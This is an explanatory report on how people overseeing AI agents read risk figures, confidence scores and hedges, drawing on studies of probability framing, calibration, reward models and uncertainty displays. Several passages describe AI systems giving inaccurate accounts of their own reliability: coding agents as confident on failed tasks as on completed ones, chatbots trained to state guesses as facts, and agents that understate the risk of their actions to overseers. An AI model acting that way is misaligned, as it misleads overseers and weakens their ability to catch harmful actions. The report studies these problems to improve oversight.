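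The choice of period also affects how serious a risk looks. A 0.1% risk per approval can be presented as 1% over ten approvals, 9.5% over 100 or 63% over 1,000. People should respond less to a given figure when it covers a longer period. A 26% chance of a flood over 30 years means a yearly risk of about 1%, while the same chance over 200 years means about 0.15%. Chaudhry and colleagues found that larger figures made people more cautious, but less sensitivity to the size of the figure when the period was long. A system that reports cumulative risk to an overseer should therefore use the number of approvals the overseer expects to give, and show the expected benefit over the same number.

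### Comparing the risk with familiar ones

Small probabilities are also hard to judge because people have nothing to compare them with, so few people know whether 0.01% is high for a given kind of action. *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, 2001) tested whether people could tell safer chemical plants from more dangerous ones when given the chances of a serious accident, along with comparisons such as the risk of dying in a car accident.

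Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need fairly rich context to tell low probabilities apart, including scenarios from different points on the probability scale that evoke their own feelings of risk. A single comparison may therefore not be enough. A display for an overseer might place "0.1% chance of data loss" between two familiar actions, a routine file edit at 0.001% and a database deletion at 1%. The overseer could then see that the proposed action is a hundred times as likely to lose data as the file edit and a tenth as likely as the database deletion.

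Comparisons can also mislead. A 0.1% risk looks safe next to a 5% risk, even if the action is worth taking only when the risk is below a break-even point of 0.05%. Whoever picks the comparisons can influence the decision without changing the estimate. Including the break-even probability would show the overseer whether the proposal's risk is too high, not only how it compares with the risks of other actions.

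### "1 in X" or a fixed denominator

A 0.1% risk can also appear as "1 in 1,000" or "10 in 10,000". In seven experiments, Pighin, Savadori and colleagues found that people's impression of a risk depended on which of these forms they saw (*The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*). Later work found that a risk generally seems larger as "1 in 200" than as "5 in 1,000". This may be because a single victim is easier to imagine, but the explanation is not settled.

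The effect varies between studies. In one series of five attempts to repeat it, three showed no statistically significant difference. But *1-in-X bias* reports experiments with 975 people in which the format raised estimates of disease risks and affected decisions. The higher estimates were less accurate, since people already overestimated these risks in the other format.

*The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices* (Pighin, Bogani and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the format of a risk matters when people have money at stake. Participants received £1 and could either give up a few pence for certain or enter a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. When the certain loss was 5 pence, the same as the lottery's average loss, fewer people entered the lottery if its risk appeared as "1 in 20" than if it appeared as "5 in 100". The same happened at 6 pence, which means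 the format led some people to pay more than the lottery's average loss. The effect disappeared at 7 pence, so the format seems to matter mainly when a decision is close.

A 5% risk is large by an overseer's standards. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* covers smaller risks and reports that the same probability seemed lowest as a percentage, higher as "x in 100" and "x in 1,000", and highest as "1 in x". The "1 in x" format raised perceived risk by 30 percentage points compared with a percentage, though the gap may shrink at around 0.1%, the smallest risk compared. Pighin and colleagues describe another study in which people were less willing to holiday in a country where "1 in 3,811" people had COVID-19 than in one where "26 out of 100,000" did, though the rates are the same.

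Stating small risks as "1 in X" might lead overseers who would otherwise dismiss them to take them seriously, but it could make those who already overreact do so even more. It also makes risks harder to compare, because a larger number after "1 in" means a smaller risk. With a fixed denominator, as in "2 in 10,000" and "15 in 10,000", the overseer can see at once which action is riskier and by how much.

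### Whether it can be rational to ignore a tiny risk

Some philosophers defend ignoring very small probabilities. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a wallet containing $1 and promises to pay back $1 billion tomorrow. If the chance that the stranger is honest is more than one in a billion, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people find that conclusion absurd. An overseer would face a similar problem if an AI agent's reports listed a one-in-a-billion risk of unlimited disaster for every routine edit, since even at those odds the expected harm would outweigh any benefit.

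One solution is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero and maximise expected value over the remaining outcomes. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, sets out four objections. Any threshold seems arbitrary, and it is odd for the rules of rational choice to change abruptly there. Rounding down can also mean ignoring outcomes that matter, and it gives no help in choosing between two options that are both below the threshold. If one missile has a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping an asteroid and another, at the same price, has half that chance, the first is clearly better, but someone who rounds both chances to zero cannot tell which to choose.

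The philosopher Richard Chappell gives the example of an asteroid that will end all life on Earth. A billion people could each make a moderate sacrifice that independently lowers the risk by one in a billion. Their combined efforts would be well worthwhile, but if everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody acts. Overseers can make the same mistake with repeated actions. If they ignore risks below 0.2%, they would allow 1,000 actions that each have a 0.1% risk of harm. If the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one causes harm.

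One defence of rounding down is that people reasonably care about what will probably happen, not only about averages. Given a choice between $990 for certain and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of winning $1 million and a 99.9% chance of losing $10, someone might sensibly take the $990, although the gamble is worth one cent more on average. This defence is strongest for a choice made once. Someone who could take the gamble millions of times could reasonably expect roughly the average result, and an overseer who approves thousands of similar actions is closer to that position.

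Rethink Priorities prefers a different defence. It argues that people may treat tiny probabilities as zero when deciding, if the evidence is too coarse to tell those probabilities apart. A weather forecaster may be able to distinguish a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but perhaps not 11% from 12%. Similarly, nobody has evidence that could distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance that the mugger is honest from a one-in-two-billion chance, yet the decision may depend on the difference. There may also be equally unlikely outcomes that favour the opposite choice, such as a second mugger who would offer more.

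This defence does not cover a 0.1% risk estimated from a record of 10,000 similar actions, because that is enough evidence to distinguish the risk from zero. It also does not excuse people who bid nothing to avoid a known 1% risk, since the thresholds in this debate are far lower, such as one in 100 million. Rethink Priorities also accepts that rounding down looks reckless when one outcome dominates and underestimating its probability would be much worse than overestimating it. Overseers are often in that situation. The analysis behind a tiny estimate may also be flawed, so the true risk could be well above the stated one.

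In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. The break-even formula gives the same result. For an action that gains $1,000, the break-even risk is about one in 1,000 if the possible loss is $1 million, and about one in a million if the loss is $1 billion. A single threshold for ignoring risks would be too strict for some decisions and too lax for others.

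Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" and concentrate on present harms. He argues that wrongly dismissing a catastrophe does so much more harm than wrongly worrying about one that the burden of proof lies with those who want to dismiss it. One objection is that, as in Pascal's mugging, his principle could forbid almost anything if the imagined disaster is big enough. Price calls this a reasonable point and says that any practical answer must rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. He adds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His reply therefore allows some small risks to be treated as zero when the warning has no expertise behind it.

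His main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had damaged the O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rockets, had predicted such a failure six months earlier and argued for hours against launching in freezing temperatures. A NASA manager replied, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

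NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Over 100 launches, assuming independent failures, the first figure means a 0.1% chance of losing at least one shuttle and the second a 63% chance. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch did not think the danger was remote, and the managers' figure was probably wrong before anyone decided whether to ignore the risk. The case is therefore better evidence for listening to the people who know the system than for worrying about every tiny probability.

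## Giving confident answers too much weight

An overseer often can't tell which of several advisers knows a system best, and may trust the one who sounds surest. Suppose two AI agents review software changes, and each is right 80% of the time when it calls a change safe. Both call a change safe, but the first says it is 80% sure and the second says it is 95% sure. If a safe change gains $1,000 and a harmful one loses $9,000, approving the change is worthwhile only if the chance that it is safe is above 90%. An overseer who relies on the first agent's estimate will reject the change, while one who relies on the second's will approve it and lose $1,000 on average.

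### Confidence as a sign of accuracy

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) report three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who stated how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, and the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. His confidence made them think that he knew more and had made more correct predictions. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb for judging advisers' knowledge and accuracy by their confidence.

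Giving more weight to confident people often works. The Conversation's *Confused about who to believe when information clashes* describes a game theory proof that everyone ends up believing the right answers if people speak with confidence in proportion to how sure they are and listeners are swayed in proportion to that confidence. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* on pairs of people who had to identify a target together when only one of them had strong information about it. The better-informed partner tended to be more confident and so more persuasive, especially when the targets were geometric shapes instead of faces. But both partners earned money by finding the right answer, so neither had a reason to bluff.

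Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy when speakers gain from being believed whether or not they are right, or when they can't tell their good answers from their bad ones. Confidence can also depend on how someone asked the question. Wixted and Wells (2017) conclude that eyewitnesses who are highly confident when they first identify a suspect are surprisingly accurate if the police test them properly, but that an unfair line-up makes even the most confident identifications much less accurate. The coding agents described at the start of this report estimated nearly as high a chance of success on tasks they failed as on tasks they completed, so an overseer could learn little from their confidence.

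People revise their view of a confident source once they see it make a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments in which errors damaged the credibility of confident witnesses more than that of hesitant ones. *The Psychologist* describes a case with two witnesses to a car accident. People found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. They then found the hesitant one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) argue that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they have evidence of how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy.

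*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) reports that people who score well on a test of reflective thinking tend to see a highly confident forecaster as incompetent, unless the situation clearly allows certainty. People also see more expertise in advisers whose confidence varies from one forecast to the next. An AI that is "95% sure" of everything might therefore lose a careful overseer's trust before it makes a mistake.

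### Long explanations and plain wording

A chatbot's answer usually comes without a probability, so readers have to judge its reliability from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, with explanations written by the same models. Each person estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was correct. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, but they didn't show participants these confidence figures.

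Readers generally thought the models were more accurate than they were, especially on multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers wanted a wide range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of the selected questions correctly, so someone used to a more reliable chatbot could reasonably have guessed higher. That would not explain why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the discrimination scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models' own confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78 and the readers scored about 0.6. The models' confidence was a useful indicator of which answers were doubtful, but their explanations did not make this clear to readers.

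Longer explanations also made readers more confident. A typical long explanation from GPT-3.5 had 115 words and a short one had 34, while some participants saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The answer was the same in each case, so the length did not indicate whether it was right. Readers were no better at spotting wrong answers with a long explanation (0.54) than with only the sentence (0.57). An overseer who asks an agent to justify a risky action in more detail may therefore become more convinced without learning anything about the risk.

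Readers did respond sensibly to plain statements of doubt, giving the lowest probabilities after "I am not sure", higher ones after "I am somewhat sure", and the highest after "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which this wording happened to match the model's own confidence. Readers' calibration and discrimination were both better in this subset than with the models' usual explanations. This was a simulation based on responses already collected, and nobody used a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence.

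Matching the wording also did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They mostly lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they replaced were right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps more when the reader can act on it. For example, an overseer who can't judge a command can still reject it or ask a colleague.

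### When confidence points the wrong way

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested how people's decisions change when an AI is confident about the wrong answers. In the study, 184 people were given 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. For each puzzle, they chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was a script that gave the right answer to half of the puzzles. In an earlier pilot, people working alone had answered about 26% of the puzzles correctly.

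People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the AI's advice when its confidence matched its correctness, but by only 2 points when it did not. People were more likely to follow wrong advice when the AI expressed high confidence, but the effect was larger for correct advice. The researchers' measure of how strongly people resist correct advice was 0.53 when the AI expressed high confidence and 5.96 when it expressed low confidence. An overseer can easily dismiss a correct warning if it is hesitant, so such a warning may be as dangerous as a confident mistake.

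Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of advice "calibrated", but they apply the word to single answers. They counted an answer as calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. An AI that is calibrated in the usual sense is sometimes confident and wrong. If it gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, 20 of them should be wrong, and all 20 would be classed as miscalibrated in this study if 80% counted as high confidence. An AI whose answers were all "calibrated" in the study's sense would be confident only when it was right, and doubtful the rest of the time, which is close to perfect discrimination. A company therefore can't use the 20-point gain to estimate how much calibrating its AI's confidence scores would help.

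*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing calibration itself. In the first of its two experiments, 126 people guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People's accuracy improved by 12 percentage points with the calibrated AI but by only about 7 with either of the others, so a 10-point error in the AI's average confidence removed almost half of the benefit of having it. People over-relied more on the overconfident AI and under-relied more on the underconfident one.

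### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Besides approving or rejecting, overseers can usually say that they don't know enough to decide, and then investigate or pass the decision to someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that people use this option much less when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could consult an AI declined 6%. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

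The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text and used a model that nearly always got them wrong, so that following its advice could not improve accuracy. When nothing was at stake, people without AI gave the right answer 27.5% of the time, compared with 9.2% for those with AI. Some people with AI must have given up correct answers they knew or could have worked out. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

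The second experiment also included people who earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Under this rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. The table shows their results, including the average result for six questions, which is calculated from the percentages.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong | Average confidence | Result for six questions |
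|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 21% | 33% | 46% | 38 out of 100 | 8-cent loss |
| With AI | 2% | 17% | 81% | 74 out of 100 | 38-cent loss |

People with AI had an average confidence well above the 50% break-even point, so they probably thought answering was worth the risk. Their main problem was that they misjudged their chances of being right, which higher stakes alone do not correct. In a third experiment, the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question. People with AI then declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, while people without AI declined 41% under the same stakes. Those with AI also consulted it less and were right more often. Results were similar in the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically.

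If an AI is usually right, it is sensible to give fewer "don't know" answers, and participants had no particular reason to expect this one to fail. These experiments therefore do not show that people should decline more often when they have a good AI. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people decline as rarely when the advice is usually right. The subject may also matter, since few people have firm views on a turtle's colour in an animated film. Professionals with their own knowledge can give AI advice too little weight, like the radiologists who gave an AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight they should have.

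### Catching the AI's confidence

An AI's stated confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgment. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 270 people used details such as a person's age, education and job to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and rated their confidence in each one before seeing any advice. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average stated confidence was 80%, so it was well calibrated overall.

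People's average confidence moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it, and afterwards remained closer than at the start. This happened even when people only watched the AI make the decisions. No group went without the AI in the middle stage, so some of the change may have come from practice. But accuracy did not improve, and some people who began more confident than the AI became less confident, which suggests that practice was not simply making everyone surer.

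The people in this study were right about 64% of the time on their own, so an 80% confidence that was appropriate for the AI was too high for them. Most were already overconfident, though less confident than the AI, and moving towards its confidence made their calibration worse. Before they used the AI, the more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident, but this link disappeared during the middle stage and did not return. These results fit the earlier finding that novices became better calibrated after practising with an AI that understated its reliability.

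An AI's confidence can make people more confident themselves, which can even lead them to reject its advice. Among people who used the AI as an adviser, those with worse calibration more often stuck to their own wrong answer when the AI was right. Li and colleagues suggest that the AI had made these people surer of themselves and so less willing to listen to it. An overseer who spends months with a reliable, confident agent might similarly become surer of decisions that the agent had no part in.

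### How training on human approval rewards confidence

Developers often train chatbots using a second AI system called a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answers they will prefer. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer confident answers, both systems are likely to learn that preference. Participants in Fregosi and colleagues' study did seem to prefer confident advice. On a four-point scale, they rated the usefulness of high-confidence advice at 2.48 and low-confidence advice at 1.87. Their ratings differed much less between advice whose confidence matched its correctness (2.21) and advice whose confidence did not (2.09).

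Reward models still favour confident phrasing. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some right and wrong answers to questions in maths and other subjects. An ideal reward model would rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a direct wrong answer. All five models instead tended to prefer direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer had a hedge, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

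A chatbot trained with such a reward model would score better by stating a guess as a fact, even when the guess was wrong. Fein and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining the reward models. They compared a model's internal activity for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, found the pattern that separated the two, and removed it. The models then preferred the direct version on questions where they could pick out the right answer, and the hedged version where they could not.

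Reward models don't always give higher scores to the qualities that impress readers. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured long answers, but several newer ones penalised them, sometimes so much that they scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Ulmer and colleagues review research on older models, which found that reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. A 2023 study they cite found that training on human feedback improved the calibration of the probabilities that models stated in numbers. So when a chatbot's answer sounds certain, asking it for a numerical probability may give an overseer a more accurate idea of how uncertain it is.

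Human approval is one possible source of overconfidence, and scoring only the final answer is another. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes this second common method, in which a model earns 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model has no reason to admit that it doesn't know. Taking away a point for a wrong answer would make guessing worthwhile only above a 50% chance. Marcoccia and colleagues used this rule to pay people. Developers of the leading reasoning models have not documented the rewards they use, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of a current model's confident tone comes from human approval.

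### Learning what an AI's confidence is worth

Readers could correct for an overconfident AI if they noticed the problem, but few notice it unaided. In Li and colleagues' experiment with city photographs, only 26% of the people who used the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those who used the underconfident one recognised that it was underconfident. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right.

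With immediate feedback, people can quickly learn what an AI's confidence means. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that claim. People judged whether the AI was right and found out at once. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could do well over the 50 rounds only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was right half the time in every group.

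| AI's confidence | People's accuracy, rounds 1–10 | People's accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence that was too high or too low almost as easily as they learned to use standard confidence. They had much more trouble with reversed confidence, which is higher when the AI is more likely to be wrong, and 44% of the people shown it never learned to judge the AI well. An overseer can probably adjust to an agent that is right 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, but may struggle with one that is most confident when it has misunderstood the task.

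Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If c is the confidence the AI states and v is the reader's belief that the AI is right, then:

log odds of v = b + w × (log odds of c)

Here b is the reader's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. On average, people began with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69. With those values, they read a stated 90% as 89%, 50% as 65%, and 10% as 29%. So new users may trust an AI's doubtful answers too much, even if they judge its confident ones about right.

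After each answer, the reader compares v with what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and adjusts b and w in proportion to the difference. The change in w is also proportional to the log odds of the stated confidence, so readers adjust most after confident mistakes. Suppose a reader starts with the average values of b and w, and the constant of proportionality is 0.2 for both. If the AI is wrong after saying 90%, the reader will treat its next "90%" as 75%. If it is wrong after saying 60%, the reader will still treat "90%" as 86%.

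The task was easier than most real ones. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect learner could have reached 97% accuracy, and people had no judgment of their own to weigh against it. In the second city-photograph experiment, the researchers gave another 126 people feedback and also told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. But they also lost trust in its answers, which were still right 70% of the time, and used its advice too little. Overall, the extra help did not improve their results. The sensible response to an overconfident AI is to lower its stated probabilities and keep using its answers, but people seem to find it hard to do both.

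### How trust recovers after confident mistakes

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured how long people's loss of trust lasts after an AI gives confident wrong answers. People saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a stated confidence, judged whether each answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment. They then learned the correct answer and how much they had won or lost. For some people, the AI was confidently wrong on questions 11 to 15 and otherwise behaved normally.

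After question 40, people who had seen the five confident mistakes judged the AI's answers as accurately as those who had not (90% and 88% correct). But they still bet less, an average of 5.3 cents compared with 6.8, and so earned less. A single confident mistake had a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. Right answers given with low confidence also reduced trust, but less than confident mistakes did.

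This caution may have been reasonable, since the AI had failed badly without warning and nobody told participants that it wouldn't do so again. Participants in the experiment kept learning whether the AI was right, however little they bet. But an overseer who loses trust in an agent and starts rejecting its actions usually can't find out which of the rejected actions would have been safe. If the agent improves, for example after an update, the overseer will have no evidence of it.

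### When feedback is rare

Confidence has the most influence when people can't easily check whether an adviser is right. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, first tested advisers whose errors were easy to see. In that study, 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs, with advice from a fictional adviser whose confidence averaged either 95% or 30%. They learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs, and those whose confident adviser had been wrong gave that adviser low credibility ratings.

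In a second study, people either could not get feedback or had to pay for it, and confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in paying to see an adviser's record when the adviser was more confident. Overseers who behave the same way will check an overconfident agent's record least, although it most needs checking.

When harms are rare, overseers are slow to learn that an agent understates its risks, even if they see the outcome of every action. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, people saw the AI make about 25 mistakes in 50 rounds. If an agent's stated risk is 0.1% per action but 1% of its actions do harm, an overseer would have to approve about 2,500 actions to see 25 harmful ones.

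A company can learn sooner that an agent understates its risks by combining the records of many overseers. Suppose the agent puts the average risk of harm at 0.1% per action, but the actual rate is 1%. If 20 people each approve 100 actions, each will see one harm on average, which could be bad luck. Together they will see about 20, rather than the two expected from the agent's estimates.

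## Hedges, percentages and highlighted text compared

Suppose an AI agent is 80% sure that a script deletes only temporary files. It can express its doubt to the overseer in several ways.

| Format | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|
| First-person hedge | "I'm not sure, but it seems the script deletes only temporary files" |
| Impersonal hedge | "It's not clear, but it seems the script deletes only temporary files" |
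| Percentage | "The script deletes only temporary files (80% confident)" |
| Label | "The script deletes only temporary files (medium confidence)" |
| Marked text | The plain sentence, with the word "temporary" shaded red |

The format can affect how often people agree with the AI, how much they check, how sure they feel and how often they are right. A format that makes people agree less helps with over-reliance only if they reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting as much of the right advice.

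### Telling right advice from wrong

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 900 would gain $1,000 each and 100 would lose $5,000 each. An overseer who can't tell them apart approves 80% of both kinds and gains $320,000 overall. If the agent adds "I'm not sure" to every message, the overseer might become warier and approve only 60% of both kinds, which reduces the gain to $240,000. If the hedge instead appears mainly on harmful proposals, the overseer might approve 75% of the good ones and 40% of the harmful ones, and gain $475,000.

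Approving everything would earn $400,000 here, and an overseer who approves the same share of good and harmful actions earns that share of the $400,000. A general loss of trust therefore raises earnings only when approving everything would lose money, and in that case rejecting everything would be better still.

A simple measure of whether a format helps is the acceptance gap:

acceptance gap = share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted

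Several experiments use yes-or-no questions on which the AI is right half the time. People are then right whenever they accept right advice or reject wrong advice, so:

accuracy = 50% + (acceptance gap / 2)

If the gap is zero, people do no better than by tossing a coin, however trusting or cautious they are.

### "I'm not sure, but"

In 2023, in an early test of hedges, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that were hard to look up (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024). Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, and for another, half began with an impersonal one.

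| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Confidence in their own answers (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges lowered agreement and raised accuracy. By the formula above, the acceptance gap grew from roughly 28 points to 46. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by less, and the differences were not statistically significant.

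The improvement is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether an answer was right. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check other sources. When an answer had a first-person hedge, 57% of people said they had relied on the AI, compared with 73% when it had none, and more of them searched the internet themselves (34% compared with 23%). But people were right about as often on answers with a hedge as on answers without one, so the hedges may have made them more careful with the system as a whole. This explanation is tentative because the groups did not differ significantly in their overall use of other sources.

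A hedge can therefore help even when it carries no information, if the reader has a good way to check. For an overseer who has no way to check the script, the hedge would only reduce trust. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. People who had no AI did about as well as those who saw the hedges, and took less time, though doing without the AI would have been harder if it had been more accurate.

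Hedging some answers can also make the others look more reliable than they are. One participant wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

### Confidence scores and labels

Confidence scores can make people's trust in an AI match its confidence without improving their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 participants predict from facts such as age and occupation whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. On these cases, participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI 75%. Some participants also read how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people.

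When people couldn't see the AI's confidence scores, they switched to its answer about equally often whatever its confidence. When they could see the scores, they switched more often if the AI's confidence was above 80%, and seemingly less often if it was below 60%. The pattern was the same when they had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its answer. But the scores did not make people's final answers more accurate.

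This seems to be because people and the AI found the same cases hard. When the AI was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so there were few mistakes for the score to correct. When it was unsure, their answers were no better than the AI's. If an AI is right in 55% of its low-confidence cases, someone who is right in 50% of those cases loses accuracy by overruling it, while someone who is right in 70% gains accuracy. The score is therefore more useful to an overseer who knows something the AI does not, such as which server the script will run on.

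Zhang and colleagues also showed nine people a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the AI's prediction. The charts did not help them tell which predictions to trust, although nine people are too few for a firm conclusion. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes similar results for explanations elsewhere. Access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust in answers they barely support.

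Labels such as "high", "medium" and "low" are quicker to read than percentages, but, as with verbal probabilities, a single label can cover risks both above and below the break-even point. People also follow wrong answers labelled "high confidence", as they did in Fregosi and colleagues' logic puzzles. Warren and colleagues compared labels with percentages, but measured only how accurate an answer seemed to people.

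### Marks on words and reasoning steps

A long answer can mix nearly certain claims with near-guesses, and a single score hides the difference. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed displays help. They gave 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o-mini that were right half the time. One group saw no uncertainty display, and another saw a bar with one score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that linked the main claim to the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A fourth saw doubtful words shaded red.

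| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% | 4.25 | 66% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 4.09 | 62% |
| Scores on reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 4.16 | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% overall, with a rise of about 6 points for both right and wrong answers. People therefore trusted the AI more without becoming better at choosing when to trust it, whereas a hedge on every answer has the opposite effect on trust. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marking individual words reassures readers about the rest of the text.

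Another problem is that the shading showed how likely the model was to produce each word, not how likely the claim was to be true. A model might put nearly all its probability on saying that a script removes files, but split that probability between the words "removes" and "deletes". The display would then shade the word even though the claim was not in doubt.

The diagram of reasoning steps did not change agreement, but it reduced checking. People opened a linked source for 32% of answers, down from 56%, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. They may have treated studying the diagram as a form of checking, although everything in it came from the same AI. An overseer could make the same mistake by examining a neat diagram of an agent's reasoning instead of opening the script. The diagram also lowered people's confidence in their own answers the most, while the single score lowered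 it less.

Some people used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise". The level of detail may not be the only cause of these effects, because the displays also differed in layout and in the method used to estimate uncertainty. The researchers also did not correct the estimates for overconfidence, so better estimates might have had different effects.

Even when a highlight is accurate, the reader still has to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that ranks the doubtful passages in a long answer, explains the doubt and suggests a response. When 18 people had to check answers with limited effort, they checked more efficiently with this tool than with ordinary confidence cues, and found the work less demanding. The study is small and cannot show which feature helped most. But an overseer would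 probably find "check which folder the script treats as temporary" more useful than a red highlight on the word "temporary".

### Hedges in the right and wrong places

The value of a hedge depends heavily on where it appears. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) examines this with a building task. A person describes the pieces of a pattern, and an AI picks them from a set of 24 and places them. The person can't see which piece the AI has chosen, and the AI's report may only repeat the person's vague words, such as "I placed the pink piece".

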